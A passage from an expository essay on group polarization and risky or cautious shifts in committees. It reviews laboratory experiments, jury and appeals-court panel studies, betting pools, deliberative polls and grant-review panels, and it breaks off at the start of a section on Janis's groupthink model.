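In the last row, each member starts out 90% confident that the product is safe, then sees a report that lowers the estimate to 70%. If approval required 60%, each member would approve the product alone, but the committee should unanimously reject it because the five reports together are strong evidence that it is unsafe. Someone who knew only the members' opinions and the final decision could not tell this sound decision from a failure of judgment.

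Sobel proves a stronger version of this point. If nothing is known about the members' evidence, essentially any finite record of individual recommendations and group decisions could have come from a rational group. Because pooling can fit almost any result, it is hard to test as an explanation for the experiments. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) makes a narrower claim, identifying conditions under which the best choices for well-informed groups vary more from case to case than the best choices for individuals do. In the lottery experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, groups' choices varied less than individuals' choices, but the participants all knew the odds and had no private evidence to share.

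In *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2014) did give people private evidence. They paid 84 University of Nottingham students to decide how much of £10 to invest in a project that was equally likely to succeed or fail. Each student privately drew a card that correctly predicted the outcome two times in three. The students then discussed the investment in groups of three by electronic chat. Each chose an amount for the group, knowing that the computer would pick one of the three choices at random, then chose an amount for themselves alone.

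In 27 of the 28 groups everyone reported their card truthfully, but students did not always use the information correctly. Most reacted sensibly when the other two cards agreed, and only six of these 50 students moved their investment in the wrong direction. Mistakes were more common when the other two cards contradicted each other. Contradictory cards cancel out, so these students should have kept to the amount they chose before the discussion, but only 14 of the 34 did. Fifteen moved away from what their own card suggested and five moved further towards it.

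The experiment also helps to separate persuasion from politeness. Group members didn't have to agree, but in 15 of the groups all three chose the same amount. When the students later chose for themselves, 46 of the 84 kept the amount they had chosen for the group. Bougheas and colleagues think most of them had been persuaded. They also point out that conditions were unusually favourable, because everyone knew where the evidence came from and group members all received the same payment, so nobody had an obvious reason to lie.

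### When a shift is a mistake

A group is right to shift its position if its members learn something in the discussion that justifies the shift. If a drug panel's cardiologist and liver specialist have each examined different patients and they agree, the panel has good reason to become more confident. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) describes corroboration as one cause of polarization, because people become more confident and more extreme when they find that others share their view. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether the others reached that view independently.

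The same test applies to voting and influence. If 0.6 is each member's independent probability of judging a case correctly, rather than of favouring the risky option, a majority of five judges correctly 68.3% of the time, and the shift is an improvement. Giving one person a weight of 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each is sensible if all five estimate independently and that person's evidence is worth about 2.7 times as much as anyone else's, but it is a mistake if that person merely talks the most.

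A shift caused by social comparison is harder to justify. A member who requires a 90% chance of safety may learn from colleagues that patients have no other treatment, which is a good reason to accept worse odds. Learning that the colleagues are bolder is not in itself a reason, because it changes neither the member's estimate of the danger nor the harm a wrong decision would cause.

One can also check a committee's record over many cases. Sobel shows that if people use their information correctly, the group's average belief across all possible cases must equal each member's average belief. So discussion should make a committee more confident that some products are safe and less confident about others, and these changes should balance out. If a committee becomes more confident of safety after almost every discussion, either its members start out too pessimistic or the discussions mislead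 them.

But a committee can pass this check and still approve much more than its members would alone. Suppose again that five members each require a 90% chance of safety and each see an independent test that is right 70% of the time, and that half of all products are safe. No member would ever approve a product alone. The committee should approve whenever at least four of the five tests are good, since four good tests and one bad one raise the chance of safety to about 93%. It would then approve 28% of products, and about 94% of those would be safe. Comparing the committee with its members would show a large risky shift, but the members would be wrong to refuse those products once they had seen one another's tests.

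## What decides whether a group moves towards risk or towards caution

Groups that discuss Mr A's story usually end up bolder, but other stories make them more cautious. One is about a married man with two children and a secure but badly paid job. He could sell his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company, and the shares might triple in value or fall sharply. Frode Nordhøy found evidence of cautious shifts in 1962, a year after Stoner's thesis.

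Stoner later suggested that discussion brings out values that most people share. People may admire ambition in a young engineer but expect a father to protect his family. As Eliaz and colleagues summarise the early studies, groups went further than their average member towards risk or caution, whichever these values favoured. The explanation is useful only if researchers can identify the values before the discussion, because values inferred from the shift would fit any result.

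### The members' first leanings

The members' first opinions are a more direct guide to which way a group will move. The psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni studied them in 1969 using questions unrelated to risk. About 140 male secondary school students in France took part, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. The students rated statements about President de Gaulle and Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, first alone and then in groups that had to agree on an answer.

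In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude report that the students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle rose from an average of 0.90 to 1.18 when they answered as groups. Their mildly unfavourable view of Americans moved from −0.61 to −1.09. The shifts remained when the students answered alone again. Nobody was taking a risk or sharing the blame for one, so an explanation that applies only to risk cannot account for these results.

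David Myers and Helmut Lamm turned this pattern into a general rule in their 1976 review, *The group polarization phenomenon*. Under this rule, a group shifts further in the direction its members already lean, whether towards risk or towards caution. The rule describes averages over many groups, as EBSCO's *Group Polarization* notes in summarising the review, so a particular committee may well break it.

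An experiment by Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) applied the rule to risky decisions. Participants used a seven-point scale from 1 (firmly recommending the risky option) to 7 (firmly recommending the cautious one), with 4 as neutral. On stories where they leaned towards risk, the average moved from 2.42 to 1.67. On stories where they leaned towards caution, it moved from 5.27 to 5.45. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but only the shift towards risk was statistically significant, even though the two initial leanings were similarly strong.

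Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of this amplification was just a minority moving towards the majority. In their example, four people hold positions of +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If only the last person moves, to 0, the group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2. The mean is now more extreme, but the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 points to 2.

The mean and the majority can lean in opposite directions, so they can give different predictions. Suppose three members are at +1 and one is at −5. The mean is −0.5, so a rule based on the mean predicts a move further down the scale. But if the dissenter gives way, the group moves up. Counting the members on each side seems a better guide than averaging their answers. Lamm and colleagues accepted that the majority's influence could not be the whole explanation, since groups whose members all start on the same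 side can also become more extreme when they hear more arguments for that side.

### Lotteries with real money

Economists have compared the risks taken by groups and individuals in experiments that pay participants according to their choices, and the results are mixed. *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* (Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt, 2025) lists three studies in which groups took less risk than individuals: Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), Shupp and Williams (2008), and Masclet and colleagues (2009). Sutter (2009) and Nieboer (2015) found that groups took more risk, while Harrison and colleagues (2013) found no systematic difference.

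Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. In the lottery experiment by Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, groups differed from their mean member but not detectably from their median member. The odds may also matter, as they did in the two-choice experiment by Zajonc and colleagues.

The psychologists asked 84 male undergraduates to predict, 360 times, which of two lights would come on. In the first version, one light came on 60% of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct prediction, while the other came on 40% of the time and paid 1.5 cents. In the second version, the more common light came on 80% of the time and paid 0.75 cents, while the rarer one paid 3 cents. Every prediction was therefore worth 0.6 cents on average, but choosing the rarer light was riskier. Everyone worked alone for the first 180 trials. Some then formed groups of three, which had to agree on each prediction.

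In the 60–40 game, the men chose the risky light 51.6% of the time when alone and 46.6% of the time in groups. This cautious shift fits poorly with the rule about first leanings, because the men had leaned very slightly towards risk. In the 80–20 game, groups chose the risky light 37.7% of the time, an increase that just missed statistical significance. The psychologists had instead expected that being wrong in front of others would make groups cautious, and more so in the 80–20 game, where the risky light was usually wrong.

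They then proposed a model in which nobody's attitude to risk changes. Suppose two members of a group predict the common light and the third predicts the rare one. In the 60–40 game, the two could win 2 cents between them and the dissenter could win 1.5, so the model assumes that the majority prevails. In the 80–20 game, the two could win only 1.5 cents between them and the dissenter could win 3, so the dissenter has less reason to give in. The model assumes that members take turns in this game, and the dissenter gets their way a third of the time.

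In the model, individuals choose the risky option 44.8% of the time in the first game and 29.6% in the second, while groups choose it 42.2% and 35.8% of the time. The group predictions are fairly close to what the groups did. Under ordinary majority voting, the group figure for the second game would have been 21.1%. But the psychologists devised the rule about taking turns after they had seen the shift it was meant to explain.

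Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a shift does not require a change in attitudes. The odds were 67–33, the members announced their predictions to one another, and the experimenters imposed majority rule. Members chose the risky light 41.4% of the time, about as often as they had alone (41.7%), but the group decisions were risky only 38.8% of the time. Most members usually preferred the common light, so majority rule made the groups slightly more cautious than their members.

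### What happens if a member's vote does not count

Eliaz and colleagues propose a different reason for shifts in either direction. In their theory, how members vote depends on what they expect the group to do when their own vote does not decide the outcome.

The theory relies on a taste for certainty that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people in his study preferred 100 million francs for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Allais then removed an 89% chance of 100 million from both options, leaving an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million. Most people now preferred the second. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and someone who follows it would not switch, because both options have lost the same thing.

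Jagau and Offerman (2018), in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*, use an example to show how such a preference can affect a vote. A person chooses between €5 for certain and a 50% chance of €20. The person is pessimistic and squares the probability of receiving at least a given amount, so a 50% chance counts as only 25%. The gamble is therefore worth 0.25 × €20 = €5 to them, and when choosing alone they are indifferent between the two options.

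Now suppose this person's vote decides the outcome 40% of the time, and the group otherwise takes the safe option. A vote for the gamble gives a 20% chance of €20, a 60% chance of €5 and a 20% chance of nothing. The chance of at least €20 is 0.2, which counts as 0.04, and the chance of at least €5 is 0.8, which counts as 0.64. The value of this vote is 20 × 0.04 + 5 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 3.8. A vote for the safe option still guarantees €5. The table gives the values for each situation.

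| Situation | Value of choosing safe | Value of choosing risky |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 5 | 5 |
| The group otherwise takes the safe option | 5 | 3.8 |
| The group otherwise takes the risky option | 3.8 | 5 |

A vote for risk gives up a certainty if the group would otherwise play safe. But if the group would otherwise gamble, the outcome remains uncertain even with a vote for safety. That vote cuts both the chance of getting nothing and the chance of getting €20 from 50% to 30%, and for this person the smaller risk of nothing does not make up for the smaller chance of €20. Eliaz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, people who show Allais's pattern will always shift towards risk when the group is likely enough to take the risk anyway, and towards caution when it is likely enough not to.

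The theory predicts that members of a committee that must be unanimous will become more cautious if disagreement means refusal, and bolder if the risky course goes ahead unless everyone objects. Social custom can have the same effect as a formal rule. Eliaz and colleagues give the example of doctors debating an experimental drug, whose expectations about their colleagues may depend on the hospital's usual practice.

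Conformity often predicts the same shifts, because the option a group would take anyway is usually the one most members prefer. Jagau and Offerman designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They put 280 people at the University of Amsterdam into groups of five, which chatted online for three minutes. Each person then made six private choices, such as between €7 for certain and a 20% chance of €35, and later faced the same options again under new conditions. Some participants learned that a default option would take effect 60% of the time whatever they chose. Others learned which option most of their group had chosen earlier, and for some of these participants, one member's choice would determine everybody's pay.

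The next table shows how often people switched, as a share of the cases in which they could have. The first row compares switches towards the default with switches away from it. The other rows compare people who had been in the minority with people who had been in the majority.

| What participants knew | Switches the theory predicts | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| The default only | 26.6% | 24.4% |
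| The majority's choice, with only their own pay at stake | 42.1% | 14.4% |
| The majority's choice, with the group's pay at stake | 52.9% | 14.5% |

The default made little difference overall, although it had a statistically significant effect on switches towards risk. People in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as people in the majority. When the default and the majority differed, people followed the majority more often than the default (35.7% against 22.9%). The default could still influence people who were already in the majority.

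The results favour conformity, but the experiment left out discussion, and people learned the majority's choice without having to work it out. It also had no condition in which people faced the same choice twice without learning what the majority chose, so some of the switches may have been random. That is a particular concern in the first row, where people switched about equally often in both directions.

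An unpublished experiment by Gurdal and Miller (2010) raises another problem for Eliaz and colleagues' theory. The group took the risky option unless every member voted for caution. The theory predicts that this rule will make people bolder, but they became more cautious. Jagau and Offerman suggest that people were considering one another's wishes. Under this rule, a vote for risk changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted for caution, so it imposes a gamble on people who did not want one.

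### Thresholds and yes-or-no decisions

A committee usually has to approve or refuse. In *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift*, discussion moved people's thresholds for accepting a risk but hardly changed their yes-or-no answers. People's ratings of how likely each outcome was, and how good or bad it would be, predicted those answers very accurately.

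One way discussion could change an approval committee's decision is by changing the chance of safety its members require. If it persuades them that a false approval is only six times as bad as a false rejection, rather than nine times, the chance they require falls from 90% to 6/7, or about 86%. The decision would change only for products whose estimated chance of being safe is between those two figures.

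The members could also keep the 90% threshold but become more optimistic about the product. If their estimate of its safety rose from 80% to 92%, they would approve it, although a questionnaire about acceptable odds would show no shift. Someone checking whether a committee has become more willing to take risks should therefore record the members' estimates of safety as well as the odds they require.

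Yes-or-no choices do shift when the options are close. Across all conditions in Jagau and Offerman's experiment, people switched in 24% of the cases where they could have. The economists chose gambles that would leave people nearly indifferent, because both theories predict the most movement in such cases. A committee that mainly receives cases nobody else could settle may face similarly close choices, while one that reviews every routine application will see many cases in which no plausible shift would change the decision.

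### Who is in the group, and how the choice is worded

Lima de Miranda and colleagues tested whether the mix of men and women in a group affects the shift. They recruited 492 people in a student canteen at the University of Kiel and formed 164 groups of three strangers. Each group discussed six lotteries face to face and agreed on one. The safest paid each member €4 for certain, and the riskiest paid each member €9 or €1 with equal probability. Members also chose privately from the same lotteries, before the group decision in some groups and after it in others.

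Men choosing alone averaged 3.97 on a scale from 1 (the safest lottery) to 6 (the riskiest), and women averaged 3.02. Groups averaged 3.58 and individuals 3.48, so there was no clear shift overall. However, groups with a majority of men chose lotteries 0.29 steps riskier than the average of their members' individual choices (p = 0.042). Groups with a majority of women chose lotteries 0.07 steps safer, a difference that could easily be chance.

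Differences in members' boldness do not fully explain this, because Lima de Miranda and colleagues still found a difference between the two kinds of group after allowing for the members' own choices. But the shift in mostly male groups was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the group's choice with the median member's, and about 57% of all groups chose exactly what their median member had chosen. The prizes were also small, and the groups were made up of three strangers in a canteen, unlike most committees.

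The reason for the difference is unclear. Men may want to appear bold in front of other men, or bolder people may take the lead. In the groups that answered questions about leadership, leaders tended to be more willing to take risks than other members, but the economists could compare the group's choice with the leader's own in only 39 groups. Conformity may also contribute. In Jagau and Offerman's experiment, women in the minority switched in 53% of possible cases, and men in the minority switched in 32%. Jagau and Offerman had not predicted this difference, so it needs an independent test.

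The wording of a decision can change which option members favour before they discuss it. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 patients to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option. If five people chosen at random voted by majority, the group would take the certain option about 86% of the time with the first wording and 7% of the time with the second.

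That calculation assumes that members vote without influencing one another. A real discussion could weaken the effect if somebody noticed that the two descriptions matched. The lottery experiments in this section do not help settle this, because their participants could win money but not lose their own, whereas committees that approve products have to consider losses as well as gains.

### Which conditions matter most

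| Condition | Expected shift | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most members already lean one way | Further in that direction | Strong for opinions and ratings, across many experiments; less consistent for choices between lotteries |
| Members learn that most of the group disagrees with them | Towards the majority's choice | Fairly strong, from a large paid experiment without discussion |
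| The case is far from the members' threshold | Little or none in the decision itself | Moderate, from one experiment and simple arithmetic |
| The risky option has a small chance of a large prize | Towards risk | Weak, because the shift just missed significance |
| One option takes effect unless the members agree to reject it | Towards that option | Weak, with one experiment finding a partial effect and another finding the opposite |
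| Most members are men | Towards risk | Tentative, and sensitive to the choice of mean or median |
| The wording emphasises losses | Towards risk | Strong for individuals, but only an inference for groups |

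## Group polarization in juries, courts and expert panels

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, and their decisions affected only their own small group. Juries, courts and funding panels make decisions that bind other people, and their members may have professional training or a duty to follow rules. Researchers rarely know what the members thought before they met, so they have simulated these bodies in experiments or compared real groups with different members.

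### Juries and punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied how juries set them by forming over 500 mock juries of six from more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors learned about a case, privately recorded the punishment they favoured, and then deliberated to reach a joint verdict. Some juries set an amount in dollars, while others rated the severity of the punishment from 0 to 8.

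Juries that worked in dollars usually awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. In 27% of them, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down. When juries used a rating scale instead, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The ratings fit the rule that groups move further in the direction they already lean, but the dollar awards do not, because they generally rose. Sunstein and colleagues think that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to send a large company a message can always name a bigger number, but arguing for a smaller award may seem like excusing the company.

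Some of the rise in dollar awards could come from averaging, because a few very large figures can pull the mean far above the median. If six jurors favour $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million, their median is $400,000 but their mean is almost $1.2 million, so a jury that simply averaged would award about three times the median. Very large figures cannot have this effect on a scale that stops at 8. Averaging cannot produce an award above the highest member's figure, though, and can match it only if all six agreed from the start. The 27% of juries that reached or passed their highest member's figure are therefore the best evidence that deliberation itself made juries more severe.

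Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic, whereas averaging jurors' figures should make awards more predictable because unusually high and low figures partly cancel out. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Reid Hastie and colleagues, reports the wider programme of experiments, with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 people. Juries tended to agree about how badly a defendant had behaved but not about how many dollars to award. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the programme by the law professor Neal Feigenson, lists the increase in both the size and the variability of awards among the main findings.

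Studies of real juries give less support to a general shift towards severity. In *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2002) compared jury and judge trials in 45 large American counties. Juries and judges awarded punitive damages about equally often, and the relation between punitive damages and compensation was similar for both. If deliberation greatly inflated awards, juries should have been more severe than judges, who decide alone. But the comparison is loose, because judges may differ from individual jurors and the parties help to choose whether a judge or a jury hears the case. For a given level of compensation, jury awards varied more than judges' awards, which fits the erratic verdicts of the mock juries.

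Criminal juries usually reach the verdict that most jurors favoured on the first ballot. *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, reconstructed the first ballots in 225 trials. In 215 of these, a majority favoured one side, and the other side won in only six. Pressure from the majority, better arguments and the need for a unanimous verdict could all produce this result. A verdict also does not record how certain the jurors became, so these trials cannot show whether deliberation made their opinions more extreme.

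### Single judges and panels of three

American federal trial judges usually sit alone, but for much of the twentieth century panels of three heard certain constitutional cases. In 1973, Eleanor Main and Thomas Walker compared the decisions of lone judges and panels in civil liberties cases. Judges sitting alone decided in favour of civil liberties about 30% of the time, compared with about 65% for panels.

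Psychologists have often cited this as evidence of polarization outside the laboratory, but it fits the theory badly. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of favouring civil liberties, a majority of three would do so only 22% of the time. The rule about first leanings also predicts a figure below 30%. The theory can explain a rise to 65% only if the judges shared a commitment to civil liberties that they seldom acted on when alone.

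Differences between the cases seem a more likely explanation. Three-judge panels heard challenges to the constitutionality of laws, and their decisions could go directly to the Supreme Court, which was sympathetic to civil rights claims in the 1960s. Some civil rights lawyers, particularly in the South, preferred these panels for that reason and may have brought their strongest cases to them.

The federal courts of appeals offer a better comparison because they randomly assign judges to panels of three. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade, 2004) examines 14,874 votes in 4,958 decisions, mainly on politically contested subjects such as sex discrimination, campaign finance and environmental regulation. It uses the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough measure of the judge's politics, and classes each vote as liberal or conservative.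 A vote for a worker who alleged sex discrimination, for example, counts as liberal.

In the areas where the parties differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 35% of the time when they sat with one colleague from each party, 30% with two Republicans and 44% with two Democrats. For Democratic appointees, the figures were 51%, 45% and 63%. A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republicans therefore cast liberal votes about as often as a Republican sitting with two Democrats. Over the whole sample, the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did.

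Majority voting would produce some difference between panels even if judges ignored one another. Sunstein and colleagues calculated how much by assuming that judges vote independently, at the average rate for their party's appointees. In the kinds of case where the make-up of the panel mattered, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%.

| Judges on the panel | Liberal decisions expected from independent voting | Liberal decisions observed |
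|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 50% | 64% |

The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels was 35 percentage points, compared with the 23 expected from vote-counting alone, so something else seems to contribute. But almost all of the extra gap comes from panels with a Democratic majority. All-Republican panels were slightly less conservative than expected.

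That calculation also assumes that judges would vote independently if they didn't discuss the case, which is doubtful because they all hear the same case. A strong claim will tend to win all three votes and a weak one none, even if the judges never speak. If Republican appointees always agreed with one another even before discussion, an all-Republican panel would make a liberal decision 34% of the time rather than 27%, and the observed 29% would be a move in the conservative direction. The same record can therefore show polarization or a slight move in the liberal direction, depending on how closely the judges would have agreed without discussion.

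### Why panel effects are hard to interpret

Appeal judges never decide cases alone, so nobody knows how they would vote if they did. If Republican appointees would cast liberal votes 30% of the time on their own and Democratic appointees 63%, then one-party panels leave their members' votes unchanged and mixed panels shift them towards the middle. But if the true figures were 35% and 51%, one-party panels would be making their members more extreme. Sunstein and colleagues use judges sitting with one colleague from each party as their baseline, which favours the second reading. They acknowledge that they have no clean measure of the underlying difference between the two parties' appointees.

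A judge may also vote with colleagues without agreeing with them. Writing a dissent takes time and rarely changes the result, and the same judges have to work together for years. An outnumbered judge may go along with the others in exchange for a more moderate written opinion. Sunstein and colleagues call this a "collegial concurrence". It would make mixed panels look more moderate even if nobody had changed their mind.

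The effect is also absent in some areas of law. In abortion cases, Democratic appointees voted for the pro-choice side 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%, but the other judges on the panel made little difference. A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees still voted for the pro-choice side 68% of the time. Capital punishment cases showed a similar pattern. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges hold such firm views on these subjects that other panel members cannot change their votes. In criminal appeals and disputes over government takings of property, Democratic and Republican appointees hardly differed, perhaps because precedent left judges little discretion or because they agreed about the principles.

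Later work has confirmed that a panel's make-up affects its decisions, but has not settled why. Cohen (2024) found that panels with more Democratic judges were more likely to side with the seemingly weaker party. In civil cases between parties of apparently equal power, they were less likely to defer to the lower court. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who sit with a specialist in the relevant area of law tend to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. These judges may be sensibly deferring to the specialist's knowledge, but specialists may also vote more ideologically than other judges, so their colleagues may be deferring to their politics too.

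*The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a book by Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, tested several sets of voting data and found that judges in the minority tended to go along with the majority and that the panel's make-up affected decisions. It found no group polarization. This seems the safer conclusion, because the voting records show that judges affect one another's votes but not how each judge would have voted alone. Without that comparison, they can't show that like-minded judges push one another beyond their own opinions.

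One panel member with a different outlook can have a large effect. Sunstein and colleagues describe a study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of how the appeals court in Washington, D.C. reviewed federal agencies' interpretations of the law. Supreme Court precedent at the time told judges to uphold any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In cases where Republican appointees might have been expected to oppose the agency on political grounds, panels of three Republicans overturned its interpretation 67% of the time. Panels with two Republicans and one Democrat did so only 38% of the time, although the two Republicans could have outvoted their colleague. Cross and Tiller argue that a potential dissenter can threaten to point out that the majority is ignoring precedent. If so, the third judge's influence depends on having an accepted rule to cite.

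### Bets, investment funds and interest rates

Other evidence suggests that groups make people more moderate. Every year, Alaskans bet, alone or in pools, on the minute when the ice on the Tanana River will break up. In 2002, a ticket cost $2 and the closest guess won $304,000, split between winners if they tied. In *Moderation in Groups*, Adams and Ferreira (2010) used the names on the tickets, such as "7 Lucky Ladies", to sort 290,051 guesses by whether an individual or a pool made them.

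Pools and individuals both guessed 4 May on average, the same as the average break-up date since 1917. But the pools' guesses were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 5.94 days against 6.84 for individuals, and they followed the historical pattern of break-ups more closely. A bet on an unusual date is less likely to win, but fewer people would share the prize. So the pools generally made safer bets, although it is hard to say whether they were better ones. Adams and Ferreira found the same difference in variability when they repeated the comparison with 2008 data.

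The moderation was fairly modest. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was about a quarter lower, whereas it would have halved if each pool had averaged the independent preferences of just two members. However, pools entered 24 guesses each on average, so they could spread them over several dates instead of settling on one.

Adams and Ferreira distinguish two reasons why a group might avoid extremes. Members may compromise, or people with extreme opinions may stay out of the group. Their model links the two. Suppose a pool of five people bets on the average of its members' favourite dates, and one member expects the other four's favourites to average 4 May. If that member prefers a date ten days later, they can expect the pool to choose 6 May, eight days from their favourite. If they prefer a date five days later, the gap is only four days. If leaving the pool is as unpleasant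 as a four-day gap, anyone whose favourite is more than five days from 4 May will leave. The remaining members then compromise, which makes the pool more moderate still.

People who bet both alone and in pools tended to make their more extreme guesses alone, so the difference between individual and pooled bets cannot arise only because moderate people join pools. This does not prove that discussion changed anyone's opinion, since a person could agree to a conventional date with friends and then buy their own ticket for an unusual one. A committee could differ from the pools because its members may not be able to leave easily and usually cannot act on their own opinion after losing the argument.

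Studies of investment also tend to find less risk in groups. Adams and Ferreira cite Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2005), who found that mutual funds managed by teams had less risky portfolios than those with a single manager. In earlier research with Heitor Almeida, Adams and Ferreira found that share returns varied more at firms with a powerful chief executive, where decisions depended less on agreement among the top managers. These studies cover important decisions with real money, but teams may not be the cause of the lower risk. Companies choose how to organise themselves, and a cautious company may prefer both a team and a safe portfolio. Lower risk did not clearly bring better results either, as Prather and Middleton (2002) found no evidence that teams and individual managers performed differently.

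Monetary policy has a clearer standard of success. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan had students run a simulated economy, both alone and in groups of five. The students set interest rates to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets, and had to detect economic shocks from noisy data. Blinder and Morgan reported in 2005 that groups made better decisions than individuals and took no longer to reach them. The experiment did not measure willingness to take risks, but it suggests that discussion need not push a group away from the right answer when members share a goal and get quick feedback on their performance.

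### Citizens with and without a moderator

Two kinds of discussion among ordinary citizens have produced very different results. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied about sixty people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, after screening out people whose politics did not match their city's. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members gave their opinions privately before and after.

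The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members also agreed more with the rest of their group after the discussions, which reduced disagreement within each city and widened the gap between the two. Members gave their answers privately, so they weren't merely being polite in front of the group. With only ten groups, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its likely size elsewhere.

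In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups with a trained moderator, and questions experts who disagree. Participants then give their opinions privately and do not have to reach a joint decision. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn analysed 21 of these polls in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022). Across 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue, they found no routine or strong polarization, and if anything the groups became very slightly more moderate.

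The moderators are not the only possible explanation for this difference. The Colorado groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people, while a random sample usually includes people who disagree. The deliberative polls also supplied arguments for both sides and did not ask for a consensus. Because these conditions changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. An organisation that hired a moderator but appointed only people who already agreed would copy only one part of a procedure that researchers have tested as a whole.

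### Grant-review panels

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) studied how panels of scientists score applications for research funding. They recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, and divided them into four panels. All four panels scored the same applications before and after discussing them. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another.

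Suppose two panels of three reviewers score the same application, with 1 as the best possible score. The first panel gives it 2, 3 and 5, an average of 3.3, and the second gives it 2, 4 and 5, an average of 3.7. After discussion, the first panel settles on 2, 2 and 3, and the second on 4, 5 and 5. The reviewers on each panel now agree more closely, but the panels' averages have moved apart to 2.3 and 4.7, so the application may get funding from one panel and not from the other. An observer who saw only one panel could wrongly take the reviewers' agreement as a sign that their scores were accurate.

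Pier and colleagues traced some of this to conversations about the scores themselves. A reviewer might remark that a colleague's comments were harsher than the score, and the colleague would then change the score. Such remarks help a panel use the scale consistently, but another panel may settle on a different standard. This is convergence rather than group polarization, but it still means that an applicant's chances depend partly on which panel discusses the proposal.

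### Which features seem to matter

Group composition is the best-supported explanation for why some of these bodies polarize and others do not. The like-minded Colorado groups polarized, while the mixed groups in deliberative polls did not. The court records are consistent with this explanation, although they do not show whether like-minded judges encourage one another or a mixed panel restrains its members. Whether a group is mixed depends on its members' opinions on the question at hand, because people from different professions can all favour the same answer.

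Sharing the same information is not enough to prevent polarization, since every member of a mock jury saw the same case and the dollar awards still rose. Unlike the jurors, the ice bettors had a printed record of past outcomes that showed what a normal answer looked like. A similar record of past awards might restrain a jury, but neither study tested this. Deliberative polls combine balanced briefings and trained moderators with random selection, which makes these measures promising but also makes it hard to evaluate each one separately.

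Feedback is the least certain of these features. The students in the monetary-policy experiment learned quickly how well they were doing, but Blinder and Morgan did not compare them with groups that received no score, so the good decisions may have had another cause. Grant reviewers seldom find out what a rejected project would have discovered. Members of a panel that advises against a new drug may never learn whether it would have been safe, yet they can become more confident with every meeting.

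## Groupthink: the model, the cases and the tests

A panel growing more confident without learning anything new is close to what the psychologist Irving Janis meant by groupthink. William Whyte, who criticized committees as too cautious in his book *The Organization Man*, had coined the word in 1952, according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*. Janis turned it into a theory in a 1971 magazine article and a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982.

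Janis, whose worry was the opposite of Whyte's, thought that members of a close-knit group could come to feel invulnerable, ignore clear warnings and take extraordinary risks together. If he was right, how much risk a committee accepts depends on how well its members get on, as well as on the opinions and facts they bring to the meeting.

### Janis's causal chain

Janis thought that the wish to agree came mainly from *cohesion*, the members' attachment to one another and to the group. His main principle in *Groupthink* is that the more friendliness and team spirit a group of policymakers has, the greater the danger to independent critical thinking.

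*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model as a causal chain. Cohesion, structural faults and a stressful situation make members seek agreement. Seeking agreement produces eight symptoms of groupthink and seven defects in decision-making, which make a good outcome less likely.

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Members' attachment to one another and to the group |
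| Structural faults | Isolation from outsiders; a leader who is not impartial; no tradition of methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
| Stressful situation | An outside threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures, or because of a very difficult task or a moral dilemma |
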